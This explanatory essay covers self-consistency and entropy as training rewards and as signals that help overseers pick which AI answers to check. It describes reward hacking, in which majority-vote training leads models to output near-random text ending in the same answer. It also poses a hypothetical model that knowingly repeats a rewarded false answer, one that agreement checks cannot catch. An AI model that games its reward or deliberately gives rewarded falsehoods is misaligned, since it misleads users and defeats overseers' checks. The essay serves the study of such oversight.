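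Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, can increase overconfidence even when the rewards come from an answer key. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only the confidence levels at which the model was overconfident, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so keeping some probability on alternatives does not increase it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that after such training, models often give assertive answers where they previously declined to answer.

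Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model state its confidence after its reasoning and rewarding the two parts separately. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after, and accuracy improved about as much as with ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore correct a model's stated confidence, but this doesn't restore the variety in its answers.

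Token entropy also means something different after post-training. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning nearly triples how strongly the variety of meanings in a model's outputs rises with entropy per token, so the same increase in token entropy indicates a larger increase in that variety than it would in a base model.

Post-training can reduce some kinds of variety while increasing others. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research in which models trained on people's preferences wrote code with less varied wording and syntax than base models did, but produced more valid programs that did different things. The base models' extra variety included many programs that didn't work. Someone who uses agreement as a warning sign therefore has to set a separate threshold for each model and type of task, and set it again whenever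 the developer retrains the model.

### Agreement as a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program compares each solution with an answer key. Keys take a lot of work to write for hard problems, and for some problems nobody has one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used a majority vote instead. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reached the most common final answer earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. This procedure needs no correct answers, so test-time reinforcement learning can apply it to the questions on which the model will be tested.

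The gains can be large. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three collections of problems, and each time its peak accuracy on other competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. On two collections, the vote worked about as well as an answer key. On the third, a harder one called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the accuracy it reached with an answer key. *ETTRL* (2025) reports that test-time reinforcement learning raised the same model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, by 211%.

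Other methods reward agreement in meaning, which extends the idea to answers in ordinary prose. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe one called EMPO, which groups answers by meaning and rewards each with its group's share of the samples. If six of ten answers name Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average reward is

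0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Agreement reaches 1 only when all the answers mean the same thing, which is also when semantic entropy is zero. Some other methods reward low token entropy or a high probability for the whole answer, which amounts to rewarding confidence in the top answer.

He and colleagues explain why these rewards mainly strengthen what a model already prefers. Suppose the most common answer has probability p, and training balances the majority-vote reward against a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best new probability is

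new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and grows as the penalty gets weaker. Each round multiplies the favourite's odds by k. With k = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Real training moves only part of this distance in each round, but in the same direction.

The formula is the same whether the model's most likely answer is Canberra or Sydney. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor, so the reward does not favour a sensible runner-up over a silly one.

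Accuracy can still improve, because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single sample. The model in the earlier voting example got 70% of single samples right, but its most common answer was right on 75% of questions. Training it to give its most common answer every time would raise its accuracy on those questions to 75% and no further. Shafayat and colleagues measured their gains on problems outside the training set, so the training must also have improved how the model approached new problems. For example, it may have led the model to use reasoning that usually works more often than before.

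### Learning to agree on wrong answers

On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's replies, they found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. A model that gives the same answer every time always agrees with itself, so it gets the highest possible reward.

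*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training, a small Qwen model answered 0 to two questions, one about making a sugar solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. Its written working contained the right result each time, including the 68.4 grams of sugar, but every sample ended in 0 and earned full reward. Checking only whether the final answers agreed would have missed the correct results in the working.

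The problem can begin before such an obvious collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on true answers, using the 30 AIME problems. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose much faster with training on majority votes, without a matching increase in accuracy.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. They tried five rewards based on agreement or confidence, and varied the temperature, the number of samples and other settings. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short replies, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The decline was slower with majority voting.

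They also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it had first preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers, and its answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. This result is less encouraging than it seems, because those were the same two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly. The model's most confident solutions to them were already usually right, so they were unusually easy to improve by making it more confident.

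Developers can delay or avoid the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used an answer key for 1% of the DAPO problems to decide when to stop training, and this let them stop at nearly the best moment. Training was also more stable when they took the votes from a fixed copy of the original model or used only the easiest third of the problems. Training on the 30 AIME problems caused no collapse, although the model still ended up giving the same answer to a problem almost every time.

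*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes newer safeguards, including TTRL-Guard, which is meant to intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. According to the survey, the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Rewards based on external checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, avoid this problem, but only some tasks allow such checks.

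Agreement can also guide a model without changing its weights. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, He, Liu and Sanchez (2026) sampled several lines of reasoning for questions without an answer key, kept those whose final answers had low semantic entropy, and put some of them in the prompt as worked examples. Between 91% and 100% of the selected answers were right on four sets of arithmetic problems. But accuracy rose by only two points on one set and one point on another, and fell slightly on a third, while every method scored 100% on the fourth. A model probably has little to learn from worked examples of problems it already solves consistently.

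### Why a rewarded signal is a worse check

Rewarding agreement reinforces consistent answers whether or not they are right. Suppose that, before training, a model gets 70% of questions right, and its samples are unanimous on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. A unanimous answer is then right 87.5% of the time. If training raises accuracy to 75% but also makes the samples unanimous on 99% of the questions the model gets right and 95% of those it gets wrong, a unanimous answer is right only about 76% of the time, barely above the model's overall accuracy.

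The model in this example has improved, but someone who trusts its unanimous answers as much as before will accept more errors. The same could happen with other checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Co-Rewarding, a method that also rewards agreement across related questions. A developer who uses it should expect those questions to expose fewer errors afterwards. It would help to keep some checks out of training and to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong after each round.

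### Checking on a limited budget

An overseer who can't check every answer needs a way to choose which ones to check. Mason and Anand studied this problem in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), using four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 100 questions with known answers and 100 that nobody could answer, such as questions about people who don't exist. A reviewer could check 10%, 20% or 30% of the replies, and replaced any fabrication among them with a statement that the system couldn't answer.

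Without checking, the models answered 75.8% of the questions correctly. The table shows the accuracy after checking. The first row gives the best average accuracy that random checking could achieve, calculated by assuming that every check of a wrong answer fixes it.

| How the reviewer chose replies | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
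| Longest replies | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| Token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Token entropy, plus citation lookup | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Token entropy did best among the methods that didn't look anything up. With a 10% checking budget, it raised accuracy by 5.9 points, so about six in ten checks must have fixed an error. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models were most confident about plausible claims they had made up.

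The entropy signal was reversed for citations, since invented ones had lower entropy than real ones. A model can fluently write a citation like "Smith et al., 2024" without recalling any actual paper, while a real reference requires specific details it may be unsure of. A reviewer who followed the signal would therefore have checked the wrong citations. Mason and Anand added a lookup that tests whether the cited work exists. This raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.8% at the 30% budget but lowered it slightly at the 10% budget. The gain was small partly because few of the questions involved citations.

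Mason and Anand measured the entropy of tokens in a single reply, not agreement between several replies. Resampling might work better on citations if the average entropy hides a few uncertain tokens, such as the author's name, among many predictable ones. But if every token is predictable, the model will invent the same reference each time, and only looking it up will show that it doesn't exist.

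Half of Mason and Anand's questions were unanswerable by design, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. They also warn that the signal may weaken as models become more honest. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" gives that answer with low entropy, just as it gives a confident correct answer.

### A false premise that raised no alarm

Agreement can also guide a group of models working together. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) tested a system in which a lead model gives tasks to worker models. For each reply from a worker, the system drew four more samples and computed semantic entropy and semantic density. If the entropy was above 1.1 or the density below 0.8, the lead model could ask again or choose another worker.

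This raised accuracy from 19% to 41% on questions about common misconceptions, and from 70% to 78% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. But it lowered accuracy from 55% to 45% and from 68% to 54% on two sets of questions that require connecting several pieces of evidence. On these questions, the alarms led to more reasoning along the same wrong lines and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

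One yes-or-no question was whether Judith Sheindlin, the television judge, was similar in many ways to the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. When the system used only entropy, a worker wrongly identified the founder as Andrew Mellon and described him as a wealthy financier. The entropy was 1.01, so the lead model accepted the biography and wrongly answered no. When the system used only density, the first reply triggered an alarm, but the second scored 0.803 and passed with the same kind of error. When it used both signals, the system asked several more times and eventually got the right answer.

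The entropy threshold was part of the problem. If five answers split two, two and one among three meanings, their entropy is 1.05, which also passes. A stricter threshold would produce more alarms but wouldn't catch a mistake that appears in every sample.

Entropy gave the system even less information when the workers were more capable. When Knowlton and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both roles, average entropy fell from 0.95 to 0.06, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions stayed about the same. With an average that low, at most about 5% of the workers' replies can have exceeded the entropy threshold, yet more than a fifth of the final answers were wrong, so most of these errors must have passed the entropy check.

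Knowlton and colleagues mention a 2026 healthcare system that uses semantic entropy to decide when to hand over a diagnosis. The same weakness would matter more there, because the system would treat a consistent misdiagnosis as safe. A clinical evaluation should therefore report how many dangerous errors the filter misses, as well as its AUROC. It should also measure whether doctors check unflagged diagnoses less carefully, since that could cancel the filter's benefit.

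### Limits for an overseer

Overseers often can't see the information these methods use. Mason and Anand note that early commercial interfaces exposed token probabilities, while those for recent reasoning models often don't. They also prove that if an overseer sees only the text and lacks the resources to verify it, a true answer and a plausible invention can look identical. Counting repeated answers still works without probabilities. But if the provider hides the reasoning, the overseer can't tell whether ten matching answers came from ten sound arguments or from one repeated mistake.

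Many tasks also have more than one good answer. Ten different stories show range, and ten different programs may all work. Low agreement on such tasks is therefore not a sign of a problem, and high agreement may only reflect post-training, which narrows the range of a model's answers. An overseer would have to judge whether each alternative is plausible, which agreement doesn't measure.

Repeated sampling is harder on long tasks. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions over many steps, might work for hours, so running it ten times could be very expensive. Some actions, such as sending a payment, are not safe to repeat to compare the results. Two runs can also succeed by different routes.

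Token entropy takes less compute to measure because it needs only one run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports AUROCs for predicting failure from entropy of 0.74 in simulated household tasks, 0.67 in text adventure games and 0.81 in simulated online shopping. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.66 for the household tasks and to 0.40 for the games, where higher entropy had become a sign of success. The confidence that the models had learned to state was a better predictor in both, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.72. An entropy threshold that works before training may therefore mislead an overseer afterwards.

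A model may also deliberately repeat a false answer. Suppose one model has mistakenly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, while another has learned the right answer but always gives "Sydney" because that answer earned a reward in training. If both name Sydney in every sample, no measure of agreement can distinguish the second model from the first, or from one that is certain of the correct answer. An overseer needs other evidence, such as an independent source, answers to related questions or the model's internal states.

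### One cheap filter among several

An overseer can still find some errors by checking the answers on which a model's samples disagree, but agreement isn't enough reason to trust the rest. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its samples disagree on 50 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Checking those 150 answers finds half of the errors. The other 850 answers still contain 50 errors, an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 10% for all 1,000.

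A second filter helps most if it catches errors the first one misses. A lookup that catches 60% of the 50 errors that disagreement missed leaves only 20, but all 50 remain if it catches only errors that disagreement has already exposed. This is a good reason to combine agreement with lookups and questions about related facts rather than only draw more samples. The overseer should also check some unflagged answers at random, because otherwise nobody will know how many errors the filters miss.

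The order of the filters can save money. Liu tested a system that checks token entropy first and uses a second measure only on questions the first doesn't settle. It avoided 57% of the second-stage checks and did about as well as using both measures on every question. However, both versions were barely better than guessing on the misconception questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.53, so the savings there were of little use.

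The same approach was more useful on school arithmetic. Keeping only the lowest-entropy half of the answers raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Keeping the shortest half instead raised it to 96.0%, probably because the model writes more when a problem is hard. Before sampling every answer ten times, an overseer should therefore test whether agreement finds errors that a simpler measure, such as length, would miss.
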